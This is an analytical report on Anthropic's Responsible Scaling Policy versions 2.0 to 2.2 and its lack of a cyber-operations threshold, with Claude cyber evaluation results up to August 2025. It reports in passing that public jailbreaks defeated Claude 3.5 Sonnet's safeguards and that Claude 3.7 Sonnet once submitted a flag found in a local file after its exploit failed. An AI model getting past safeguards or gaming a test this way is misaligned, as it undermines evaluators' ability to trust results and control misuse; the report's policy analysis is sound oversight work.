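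The same author came to agree with a commenter that companies should not commit to specific safeguards in advance, because nobody yet knows which will work best. This is a good reason to leave the cyber safeguards open, but a weaker reason to leave out the threshold, which would only commit Anthropic to having adequate protections by a certain point.

### Would defenders gain as much as attackers?

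Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset the CBRN danger. There is a clear reason to expect it for cyber, because a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can fix it and send the fix to every user. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes far longer.

Karnofsky describes a similar adjustment to fraud. If AI made fraud easier, early incidents might push banks to spend more on detection, including detection by the same kind of AI, before the losses grew very large. He uses this point to narrow the list of dangers that deserve a threshold, but still keeps two cyber dangers on it.

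Defenders also have disadvantages, because a fix protects only those who install it, and hospitals and factories often run old software that is hard to update. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the main arguments about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders and finds the field too varied for a single answer. It lists 44 expected effects, some of which help defenders, some of which hurt them and some of which leave the balance unchanged. The study is consistent with Anthropic's claim, which was only that defenders *might* benefit enough, but it gives little support for relying on that possibility.

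A threshold can also be based on the balance between attackers and defenders. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers' frameworks look for abilities that could shift this balance in favour of attackers. Anthropic could have set a threshold that applied only if a model helped attackers more than defenders. This would have been difficult to measure, but it would have required Anthropic to compare the two effects for each new model.

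The larger problem is that the defence argument mainly concerns who should be able to use a model. Blocking all cyber work would hurt defenders who use Claude, but weak protection of the model's weights helps only people who want to steal them. Anthropic could therefore have required the ASL-3 Security Standard for strong cyber ability and left the Deployment Standard open, as it did for automated AI research.

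Even for deployment, there are measures between blocking everyone and changing nothing. In the cyber entry, Anthropic promised to consider tiered access, which would give some users more access than others. The possibility of defensive use is a good argument for that kind of safeguard.

Anthropic has a fair point that a filter blocking cyber misuse would also block some legitimate work. Very few people need detailed help with nerve agents, but many programmers need to understand how software breaks in order to repair it. Karnofsky's standard is that safeguards should prevent more harm than they cause, counting lost benefits. In 2024, when Claude was still weak at hacking, broad restrictions on security questions would probably have failed that test. But a threshold would have applied only once a model became much better at hacking.

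### Could a cyberattack be catastrophic?

NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is the usual example of an extremely costly cyberattack. A White House assessment put its damage at more than $10 billion. The "hundreds of billions" in version 1.0's definition of catastrophe means at least $200 billion, about twenty times that, so past attacks give some support to Anthropic's doubt.

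The words "in expectation" make the standard harder to meet. If they mean multiplying the harm by its probability, a small chance of an enormous disaster can count as much as a certain smaller one. To use invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills five million people comes to 5,000 expected deaths, which reaches the "thousands" in the old definition. The same chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack comes to $1 billion, far below hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that unlikely would have to cost $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, to reach $200 billion in expectation.

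Cyber risk could still reach that level in other ways. Attacks might become frequent, and twenty on the scale of NotPetya would cost $200 billion in total. Or an attack might kill people, for example by cutting power or disabling hospitals. Anthropic's February 2025 threat model is close to the first case because it emphasises scale and frequency, but it leaves out states, which have the resources for the most damaging attacks. Anthropic might have judged the severity differently if it had also assessed what a state programme could do with Claude.

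The result also depends heavily on where one draws the line. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. NotPetya had already reached $10 billion without modern AI. SB 53 sets the line at more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic did not put a figure on catastrophe in version 2.0, so when it doubted in 2025 that cyber risk crossed "the catastrophic threshold", its policy at the time had no number to check this against.

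Anthropic was also inconsistent. Earlier in the same system card, it listed cybersecurity among the "key areas of potential catastrophic risk" that its policy required it to test, alongside CBRN weapons and autonomy. The two passages are compatible if "potential" means only that catastrophe is possible. But that possibility was also a reason to set a threshold, because companies set thresholds to decide what they will do about a danger before it arrives.

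### Did commercial interest play a part?

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive could have discouraged Anthropic from writing a new threshold, although Williams and Freund do not make that claim.

When version 2.0 came out, one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected to the conflict of interest, because the decision on each model lay with a chief executive who was "hugely incentivized" to deploy it. The commenter withdrew part of the criticism after another reader pointed out that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The complaint was about the policy in general and did not mention cyber.

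The overlap between hacking and programming is a more specific reason for suspicion. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the fast and dramatic emergence of cyber abilities partly to training that favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool, and improving that product is likely to improve Claude's hacking as well. A cyber threshold would therefore have made it harder for Anthropic to improve the product, while a CBRN threshold would not, since few customers want help with pathogens.

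This shows a motive, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic acted on it. Anthropic did set a threshold for automated AI research, which also depends on coding ability. But the minimum requirement for that threshold was better security, which customers would hardly notice, whereas the ASL-3 Deployment Standard for cyber would have restricted what they could do with Claude. A cyber threshold that required only better security would have avoided most of this conflict, and Anthropic never explained why it did not adopt one.

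## What did the entry oblige Anthropic to do?

The cyber entry committed Anthropic to studying the risk, testing for it and recording the findings, but not to adding any new safeguards, even if a model clearly had the ability described. Some of these commitments were firm, while others were closer to statements of intent.

### The undertakings and their strength

Anthropic put most of its commitments in the "Ongoing Assessment" column of the watch list. It stated its goal of setting a threshold in the paragraph above the list, and its hope of regular updates in a footnote.

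| Undertaking | Wording | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask cyber specialists how models could help attackers and defenders | "engaging with experts in cyber operations" | Consulting nobody |
| Tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber ability | "considering the implementation of" | Never discussing it |
| Testing, including specialised evaluations | "We will conduct either pre- or post-deployment testing" | Never testing |
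| Recording results | "We will document any salient results" | Omitting a result that Anthropic itself thought important |
| A threshold and matching safeguards | "with the goal of determining in a future iteration" | Giving up the goal |
| Regular updates | "We hope to publish updates approximately every 6 months" | Nothing, because it is only a hope |

Testing was the firmest obligation, but Anthropic set no deadline or standard for it. For the CBRN and AI research thresholds, testers had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. A few specialised hacking exercises, run months after a model's release, would have met the cyber testing requirement.

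Anthropic promised to consider tiered access or a phased release, in which a few users get the model first. It is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether it did. A single meeting on the question would have been enough, whatever Anthropic decided. Anthropic also promised to document results, but it did not promise to publish them. Capability Reports are internal, so a note filed next to one would have met this requirement.

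Employees could report a breach anonymously, and Anthropic planned an outside review about once a year that might have caught one. But the reviewers were to check only the policy's "main procedural commitments", and Anthropic did not specify whether these included the cyber commitments.

### What did not follow from meeting the description

For a model that met the description, Anthropic did not have to do any of the following:

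- Apply ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic wrote only that such abilities "may warrant a higher standard".
- Pause training. That duty covered models at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security.
- Make a case that the model lacked the ability. Capability Reports had to argue this only for the abilities that had thresholds.
- Test the model before release.
- Notify the US government. Anthropic had promised to do this when a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, and hacking ability alone could not create that requirement.

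As a partial exception to the last point, Anthropic expected to share evaluation details with a US government body for any model it kept for internal use or a limited release, though it did not promise to do so.

The entry did not require Anthropic to make a case that a model fell short of the cyber description. This was probably the most important missing duty, because it determined what happened when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the CBRN threshold unless it could rule that out, but it could carry on as before with a model that might meet the cyber description.

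The ASL-2 measures still applied, including refusal training and automated detection of misuse. Anthropic also had to filter the data customers used to fine-tune its models, and it had to enforce its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. The RSP required that policy to restrict at least the most harmful uses, such as content that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals". An ordinary ransomware attack on a company might fall outside that minimum, but the Usage Policy went further. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it treated a request for ransomware that could spread through a corporate network as a clear violation.

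Anthropic also promised to develop procedures for emergencies such as a severe jailbreak, including restricting access to a deployed model if nothing else worked. This was the closest the policy came to requiring Anthropic to restrict a model with dangerous hacking abilities, but it would have applied only after something had gone wrong. The ordinary ASL-2 measures did not get stricter as a model got better at hacking.

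### Two models under the same policy

Suppose that Anthropic finishes training two models in early 2025, while version 2.0 is in force. The weapons model can guide someone with a biology degree through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. The hacking model can find chains of zero-days in widely used software and use them to move through a company's network undetected, but it is no better than earlier models at weapons or AI research.

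Both models are notably more capable than their predecessors, so both go through the comprehensive assessment. Testers cannot show that the weapons model is safely below the CBRN threshold, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must treat it as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic must then implement both ASL-3 Standards, write a Safeguards Report for them, check that the model does not need stronger safeguards, and notify the US government. If the safeguards are not ready, it needs interim measures that give the same assurance, such as sending biology questions to a weaker model. If those fail too, it must withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which kind of protection is missing. It cannot train another model as capable until the required security is in place.

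The hacking model passes the same assessment easily because it is well below both thresholds. Its Capability Report can be accurate and still recommend release under ASL-2. Anthropic may not have run the cyber tests yet. If it has, the chief executive and the officer can read the results alongside the report, but the policy requires no action in response. Anthropic can start selling the model that week and begin training a more capable successor.

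Afterwards, Anthropic has to keep consulting specialists and assessing the risk, and it has to consider tiered access. It also hopes to publish an update. If it later adds a cyber threshold to the policy, the hacking model will need the safeguards that come with it, because the assessments cover existing models as well as new ones. Until then, the model can stay on the market as it is.

Anthropic could still choose to hold the hacking model back, as it did with some models in 2026. But a chief executive who wanted to do so could not cite the RSP in support if colleagues or investors objected.

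Hacking skill might also have changed the policy in one indirect way. A model this good at hacking would almost certainly be good at programming too, and would probably reach the software engineering checkpoint. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to update its list of Capability Thresholds "to consider additional risks that may arise" when a model reached this checkpoint. Cyber operations would have been the obvious candidate to add to the list.

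### Did Anthropic keep its undertakings?

Anthropic mostly met the entry's requirement to seek expert advice. Pattern Labs, a security company, reported that it had designed, run and analysed the cyber tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that it was the "expert partners" Anthropic mentioned when describing them. Pattern Labs was advertising its own work, but Anthropic's later documents are consistent with its account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 credits expert partners with helping to develop its cyber challenges, and Carnegie Mellon University with collaborating on the simulated networks. The US and UK governments' AI institutes also tested Opus 4 for cyber risks before its release, and were due to receive a lightly redacted copy of the Capability Report.

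The specialists were also supposed to assess how models could mitigate cyber threats, and there is much less evidence of that. Anthropic describes the Opus 4 tests as covering "cyberoffensive tasks". Of the challenge types listed, forensics (reconstructing an attack from logs and files) is closest to a defender's job, but the card gives no separate score for it. This gap matters because one of Anthropic's reasons for not setting a threshold was that defenders might benefit, and tests of attacking skill could not show whether that was a good reason.

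Anthropic did more than it had promised by testing both models' cyber capabilities before release. The introduction to the same system card overstates the obligation. It describes the RSP as requiring evaluations before release in three areas, including cybersecurity, and using the results to determine which ASL Standard a model needs. But the policy allowed cyber testing after release, and no cyber result could have changed a model's standard. More than a hundred pages later, the card correctly states that the policy has no formal threshold for cyber "at any ASL level". Someone who read only the introduction would have thought that the policy treated cyber the same way as CBRN weapons.

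Anthropic also published its results. The system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (shortly before version 3.0 of the policy) each have a section on cyber evaluations.

Whether Anthropic published the six-monthly updates depends on what counts as one. If the footnote meant regular reports on the cyber assessment, Anthropic's public log of developments under the RSP listed none as of May 2026. The log has no updates on cyber operations, and no entries of any kind between 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026. The February entry is about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research.

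The footnote did not specify a format, however, and it is attached to the sentence about documenting results. A system card with a cyber section could reasonably count. On that reading, Anthropic was ahead of schedule in its first year. It published the Claude 3.7 card after four months, its red team's progress report after five and the Opus 4 card after seven. These documents report how the models scored, which is useful but only part of the entry's purpose. They do not describe the investigation itself, such as what the specialists advised or how close Anthropic was to a threshold.

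There is no sign of progress on tiered access in this period. Neither the cyber section of the Opus 4 card nor the update log mentions tiered access or a phased release for models with strong cyber ability. Anthropic had promised only to discuss it internally, and may have done so.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

The next two versions of the policy have no threshold for cyber operations either. In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic reproduced the cyber entry word for word apart from one footnote's number, including the examples, the promises and the explanation of why there was no threshold. It kept the same text in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Neither changelog mentions cyber operations.

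Version 2.1 did change the text around the entry, including the paragraph about the software engineering checkpoint. Anthropic still promised that, when a model reached the checkpoint, it would share an update on its progress and begin testing for the full AI research threshold and "any additional risks". But it dropped the promise to update the list of Capability Thresholds, so the hacking model could no longer trigger that update by reaching the checkpoint. The changelog does not mention this deletion.

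Anthropic replaced its old promise about ASL-4 evaluations with what it called an iterative commitment, under which it would reconsider "the whole list of Capability Thresholds" whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete criticised this change. Anthropic's reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is fair, since a model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another.

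For cyber, the new trigger was worse than the old one. Progress in software engineering is closely related to progress in hacking, so the old trigger, the checkpoint, would have prompted a review at about the right time. The new trigger was an upgrade in safeguards. Only capabilities in CBRN weapons or AI research could require an upgrade, because only those two areas had thresholds, so a model might have become very good at hacking without ever prompting a review.

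The commitment is also narrower in the body of the policy than in the changelog. The body requires Anthropic to add any thresholds "for which the Required Safeguards would be insufficient". When Anthropic moved a model up to ASL-3, it therefore had to look for dangers that needed more than ASL-3 safeguards. A cyber threshold that needed only ASL-3 safeguards would not have qualified, although a review of the whole list would have covered it.

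Did a model reach the checkpoint before Anthropic dropped the promise? Probably not. The Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card, published about two months later, reports two tests for it:

- One used 42 real software problems that take an engineer more than an hour. A model had to solve more than half on average. Opus 4 solved 16.6 and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4.
- The other asked a model to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. At least 20% of attempts had to succeed. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%).

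Both models passed one test and failed the other. Anthropic concluded that the second test had become too easy to rule anything out, but did not announce that either model had reached the checkpoint. If Opus 4 was a borderline case, weaker models from before March 2025 had presumably not reached the checkpoint. Anthropic therefore did not break the promise, but withdrew it shortly before it might have applied.

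The replacement commitment applied almost immediately, because Anthropic upgraded to ASL-3 for Opus 4 in May 2025. There is no published account of a review of the whole list. Version 2.2 took effect that month with the cyber entry unchanged, and the update log has no further entries for almost nine months. Anthropic may have reconsidered the cyber entry and decided not to change it, but if so, it did not explain the decision.

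The Opus 4 system card already contains something like a draft threshold. Anthropic borrowed the terms "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" for two levels of cyber ability. At the lower level, a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones operate on a larger scale. At the higher level, it could substantially help sophisticated state-level attackers or massively expand their operations. These descriptions fill one of the main gaps in the entry by specifying whom the model would help. However, the card does not define "substantially", and it describes the labels as terminology, not as formal thresholds.

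### What the May 2025 activation of ASL-3 covered

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. One of the tests behind the decision was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and some with only basic internet resources. Anthropic had calculated that the risk would stay acceptable if Claude improved the plans' scores by no more than 2.8 times. Opus 4 improved them by 2.53 times, which Anthropic judged too close to that limit to rule out the danger. No cyber result could have had a similar effect, because the policy set no cyber threshold.

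The new deployment safeguards did not cover hacking. The policy only required them to protect against misuse of "the capability in question", which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) interprets as the model's CBRN-related capabilities. Anthropic's web summary says the measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN".

The safeguards focused on biology. The most important were real-time classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges. At first these covered only biological weapons, not chemical ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for finding a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics, meaning a technique that reliably gets past the protections across that whole subject, so a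 reliable way to make Opus 4 write malware would not have qualified.

The effect shows up in Anthropic's tests of how its models respond to plainly harmful requests on many topics, including cyberattacks. Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. Anthropic reports that the safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts, so the remaining failures must have been on other subjects. Anthropic does not break those failures down by subject, so readers cannot tell how many involved hacking.

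The security half of ASL-3, unlike the other half, covered everything a model could do, because it protected the weights themselves. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A criminal gang trying to steal Opus 4 for its hacking ability would have faced the same obstacles as one that wanted it for weapons.

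Anthropic designed the ASL-3 Security Standard with CBRN weapons in mind. In version 2.2, it excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights from the threats the standard must protect against. It argued that this protection was unnecessary because its CBRN threat models involve large numbers of users with unguarded access. That reasoning may not apply to cyber operations. A single capable group could use a stolen copy of a strong hacking model to attack many targets at once, so one dishonest employee might be enough to make such attacks possible.

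Cyber ability had little to do with the decision. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. Opus 4 solved the same number, although it did somewhat better on the company's other cyber tests. Opus 4 got ASL-3 security and Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 because Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker on biology. The protection for Opus 4 was also provisional, since Anthropic reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it had not crossed the CBRN threshold. Anthropic could have done so without considering the model's cyber ability.

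## How did Anthropic test for cyber operations, and what did its models score up to August 2025?

Anthropic tested its models' hacking ability mainly by giving them practice challenges and counting how many they solved. Scores rose with each flagship model between October 2024 and August 2025, but Claude Opus 4 still failed most of the challenges above the easy level, and Anthropic judged none of these models catastrophically dangerous. Later models have scored far higher, but these results were the evidence Anthropic had during most of the cyber entry's first year.

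### Which attackers was Anthropic worried about?

In February 2025, Anthropic's main concern was that unskilled groups might use Claude to launch more frequent or larger cyberattacks. Three months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described this danger in more detail and added a second one involving governments.

Unskilled groups might use a model to carry out somewhat more attacks of a kind already known to cause economic catastrophe, for instance against poorly protected targets. Elite hackers might do the same by running many operations at once. Unskilled groups might also carry out many more ordinary, small attacks. Anthropic estimated that an attack on a large company costs millions or tens of millions of dollars on average, and that all attacks together directly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

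That last range is too wide to settle whether a wave of small attacks would be a catastrophe. The policy originally defined a catastrophe as starting at about $200 billion in damage. A 20% increase in attacks would add that much if they already cost $1 trillion a year, but they would have to triple if they cost $100 billion. The answer also depends on whether many small losses can add up to one catastrophe. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only the damage from a single incident, which would exclude a wave of small attacks.

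The danger with governments was that a state with few resources could operate like an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for the most skilled and best-funded hacking groups. Anthropic thought this was most likely if models matched or surpassed human experts at finding new software flaws and writing exploits for them.

### What did the tests consist of?

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which Anthropic developed with Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular. Anthropic wanted them to be harder than public challenges and closer to real attacks. It reported results in five categories:

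- **Web:** finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.
- **Cryptography:** finding and exploiting flaws in encryption.
- **Server exploitation** ("pwn" in hackers' slang): breaking into insecure software on a remote machine.
- **Reverse engineering:** working out what a finished program does without its source code.
- **Networks:** exploring a network and exploiting flaws on several connected machines.

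Anthropic treated server exploitation as a rule-out evaluation, meaning that a model's failure would count as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic reasoned that a model without this skill could neither run an attack alone nor give an expert much help. Passing would be weaker evidence that a model has the ability, because real systems run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in.

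Anthropic also used Cybench, whose 40 public challenges come from four hacking competitions. Cybench makes it easier to compare Claude with other companies' models, but a model may have seen the solutions to public challenges during training. Anthropic did not rely on Cybench when assessing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The most realistic tests were the three cyber ranges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each from Anthropic's work with Carnegie Mellon. A model had to move through the network and extract specific data from several machines, using the Incalmo toolkit.

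In the other challenges, models had a code editor, several terminals and standard security tools. For Claude 3.7, Anthropic tested both the released model and a "helpful-only" version without the safety measures that make Claude refuse harmful requests. Testing without refusals matters because attackers can often get around them. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a joint report by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), found that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards.

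Anthropic also made helpful-only versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and reported that refusals did not lower the cyber scores. The scores it published were for the released models unless it specified otherwise. Different versions of a model did better in different subjects, and the internal Capability Report used the highest score any version achieved, so decision-makers may have seen higher figures than the public did.

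The tests measured what a model could do alone, although Anthropic's threat models were largely about what people could do with a model's help. Neither system card describes a cyber trial that compared novices working with and without Claude. Anthropic had run such a trial for biological weapons.

The tests also fell short of the ability described in the cyber entry. That entry gave three examples, and the suite did not test any of them directly:

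- **Chains of zero-day exploits.** In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designers know about the flaw. Finding it is a different task from discovering a flaw that a program's own makers have missed.
- **Complex malware.** No category asked a model to write any.
- **Extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions.** The network challenges and ranges came closest, but Anthropic did not report whether a defender would have noticed the model.

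### How did Anthropic measure difficulty?

Anthropic graded each challenge from 0 to 10 on SOLVE, a scale Irregular developed. The score reflects how hard it is to analyse the code, find the flaw and write the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge these steps require. Anthropic sorted the scores into four bands and estimated how long a person would need to solve a challenge in each.

| Band | SOLVE score | Human time, February 2025 | Human time, May 2025 |
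|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–3.9 | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours |
| Medium | 4–6.9 | 3–5 hours | 1.5–4 hours |
| Hard | 7–8.9 | Far more than 5 hours | Far more than 4 hours |
| Expert | 9–10 | Not given | Not given |

The time estimates fell between the two system cards, although the bands stayed the same. Anthropic did not explain the change but called the May estimates very rough. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* similarly describes its scoring system as a framework for making a judgement, not an objective score. The company that devised the scale also helped write the challenges, so nobody independent had checked what "medium" or "hard" meant.

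### What counted as a solution?

Most of the scores use pass@30, which requires only one success in 30 attempts and so gives much higher scores than a single attempt would.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, the chance that it fails 30 times in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so it has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 26% at 1% per attempt and 96% at 10%.

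A failure on pass@30 is stronger evidence than a success. If a model fails all 30 attempts, its success rate is probably below 10%, because a model with a 10% rate would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. A success could come from a model that nearly always solves the challenge or from one that solved it once by chance.

The measure can also hide large improvements. Irregular's report on the Claude 4 models, *From Scripts to Strategy*, describes a multi-step web challenge that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed in fewer than 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would almost certainly have received the same pass@30 score as Opus 4, despite being far less useful to an attacker.

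### What did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score?

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, a week after the cyber entry took effect. The model solved 11 of Anthropic's 23 easy challenges and 2 of its 13 medium ones. In US AISI's tests, it solved 13 of 40 public challenges. US AISI compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, the best of which solved 14. In UK AISI's tests, it completed 36% of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. Both institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

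Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 13 of the 23 easy challenges and 4 of the 13 medium ones. These totals include the three ranges, on which the model had five attempts instead of 30. It succeeded on two of them but tended to stop after extracting only part of the data. Without the Incalmo toolkit, it solved none of the four network challenges. It also solved none of the four reverse engineering challenges, and Anthropic called its ability in that field "severely limited".

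Solving a challenge did not always show the skill the challenge was meant to test. In one server exploitation task, Claude 3.7 could not connect to the target. It searched the machine it was working on and found the hidden string in a file. It then kept trying to make its exploit work, failed, and submitted the string it had found. Anthropic reviewed some, but not all, transcripts to catch cases like this.

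On Cybench, Claude 3.7 solved 15 of 34 challenges at least once, only one more than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, Anthropic described a clear improvement on the same benchmark, reporting that Claude 3.7 could solve about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% for its best model a year earlier. Both accounts could be right, because a model can become more reliable on challenges it could already sometimes solve without solving many new ones.

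Anthropic normally required a model to solve medium challenges in networks, server exploitation and one other category before running harder ones, those with a SOLVE score of 7 or more. Claude 3.7 solved medium challenges in web and cryptography, but failed both in networks and both in server exploitation. Its scores therefore did not meet the requirement, and Anthropic did not run the harder challenges.

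Anthropic released Claude 3.7 under ASL-2. The US and UK institutes also tested the model before release, and Anthropic drew on their analysis when it chose the safeguards. Anthropic gave both institutes a copy of its Capability Report, but the system card contains none of their results.

### What did Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 score?

By May 2025, Anthropic had a larger set of challenges, which included hard ones from the start. It also counted the Cybench challenges within the five categories, whereas it had kept them separate in the Claude 3.7 figures. The totals for the two generations are therefore not directly comparable. The table leaves out the ranges.

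| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7 of 8 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 3 of 4 | 7 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Server exploitation | 5 of 13 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Networks | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 15 of 33 | 25 of 58 | 31 of 58 |

The breakdown by difficulty shows how quickly the newer models' success fell away above the easy level:

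| Difficulty | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21 of 29 | 23 of 29 |
| Medium | 2 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Hard | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Outside the web and network categories, Opus 4 did about as well on hard challenges as on medium ones. In reverse engineering, it solved the only hard challenge and neither of the two medium ones. There were very few challenges, but the results suggest that a challenge that takes a person longer is not always harder for a model.

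Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 challenges on Cybench, a public benchmark, so Opus 4's lead over Sonnet 4 probably came mostly from the private challenges.

Opus 4 would have met the rule for harder tests if solving one medium challenge per category was enough, which the rule did not specify. It solved one of three medium challenges in networks, one of two in server exploitation, and at least one each in web and cryptography. Sonnet 4 would not have met the rule, because it solved no medium challenges in networks or server exploitation. This made no practical difference in May, because Anthropic gave both models the hard challenges anyway. Anthropic did not mention the rule in the new system card.

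Nine of the 14 hard challenges were in cryptography and none were in networks, although Anthropic considered the network challenges the closest to real cyber operations. The results include no expert-level challenges in any category.

Opus 4 fell short of a different standard from February. Anthropic wrote then that a model would need consistent success in server exploitation, "particularly near 100% solve rate on Easy and Medium difficulties", before it could meaningfully assist in cyber operations. Opus 4 solved five of the seven Easy and Medium challenges. In the May card, Anthropic still required consistent success but left out the figure, so its standard for ruling out danger became vaguer as its models got closer to meeting it.

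The biggest gap in the May card is its reporting on the ranges. Anthropic treated the ranges and the network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk, but it reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude 3.7 on all three ranges. Claude 3.7 had already extracted all the data from two of them, so readers cannot tell whether Opus 4 did the same on the third. Anthropic did not test Sonnet 4 on the ranges.

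### Why did Anthropic conclude that the Claude 4 models were safe enough?

Anthropic concluded from its test results that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It had not specified what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. For the biological weapons trial, by contrast, it had set a 2.8-times limit.

The card also reports the first time a Claude model solved a network challenge without a special toolkit. Anthropic considered any success on these challenges significant because they resembled real networks, but it described the overall improvement as within expectations, given Claude's progress in coding and long tasks. This explanation gives little support to the verdict, because an expected improvement can still be dangerous.

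Irregular's findings support it better. The company reported that Opus 4 adapted when an approach failed, whereas earlier models had tended to repeat themselves or work through a checklist of common flaws. But both Claude 4 models lost track of their plans when something unexpected happened. In one test, Sonnet 4 tried to save a file in a folder that did not exist. It created the folder, but then abandoned what it had been doing and tried something else. The models also chose suitable tools but misread the results. These weaknesses would matter a great deal in a long attack on a real network, where setbacks are common.

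Irregular had helped design the tests it reported on, and it had praised Claude 3.7 as "responsibly secure" in a post promoting its work for Anthropic. It therefore had little to gain from exaggerating the models' failures, which makes its account of them more persuasive.

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short note published in July, has a more worried tone than the system card. It describes "a crucial period for cybersecurity and AI", with models approaching human-level ability at attacks in some scenarios, but it did not change the verdict. The US and UK institutes also tested Opus 4 for cyber risks, but the system card does not include their findings, so they provide no independent check on the verdict.

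### Did Opus 4 solve 31 of 48 challenges, or 31 of 58?

Anthropic's results by category add up to 31 of 58 challenges solved for Opus 4 and 25 of 58 for Sonnet 4, while Irregular reports 31 of 48 and 25 of 48. Opus 4's success rate is therefore 53% on Anthropic's figures and 65% on Irregular's.

Anthropic and Irregular agree on how many challenges each model solved and disagree only on how many there were. Irregular's score of 80% for Opus 4 in the web category matches Anthropic's 12 of 15, which suggests that both used the same list and that the total of 48 is a mistake in adding up the categories.

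The better figure is 31 of 58, because a shorter list of challenges doesn't fit Opus 4's web score of 80%. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes 15 web, 22 cryptography, 9 server exploitation and 8 reverse engineering challenges, but its chart captions give totals of 13, 18, 7 and 6. With the four network challenges, the smaller numbers add up to exactly 48. If Irregular had used that list, however, Opus 4's web score would have been 12 of 13, or 92%, and no whole number of solutions out of 13 comes to 80%.

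### What did Claude Opus 4.1 score?

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the policy did not require new tests. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests, but it ran only part of its cyber suite, citing the lack of a formal threshold. This is the clearest case of the missing threshold leading to less testing.

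The only cyber score Anthropic published for Opus 4.1 was on 35 of the Cybench challenges. Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16, with 30 attempts at each challenge. Anthropic described the improvement as incremental.

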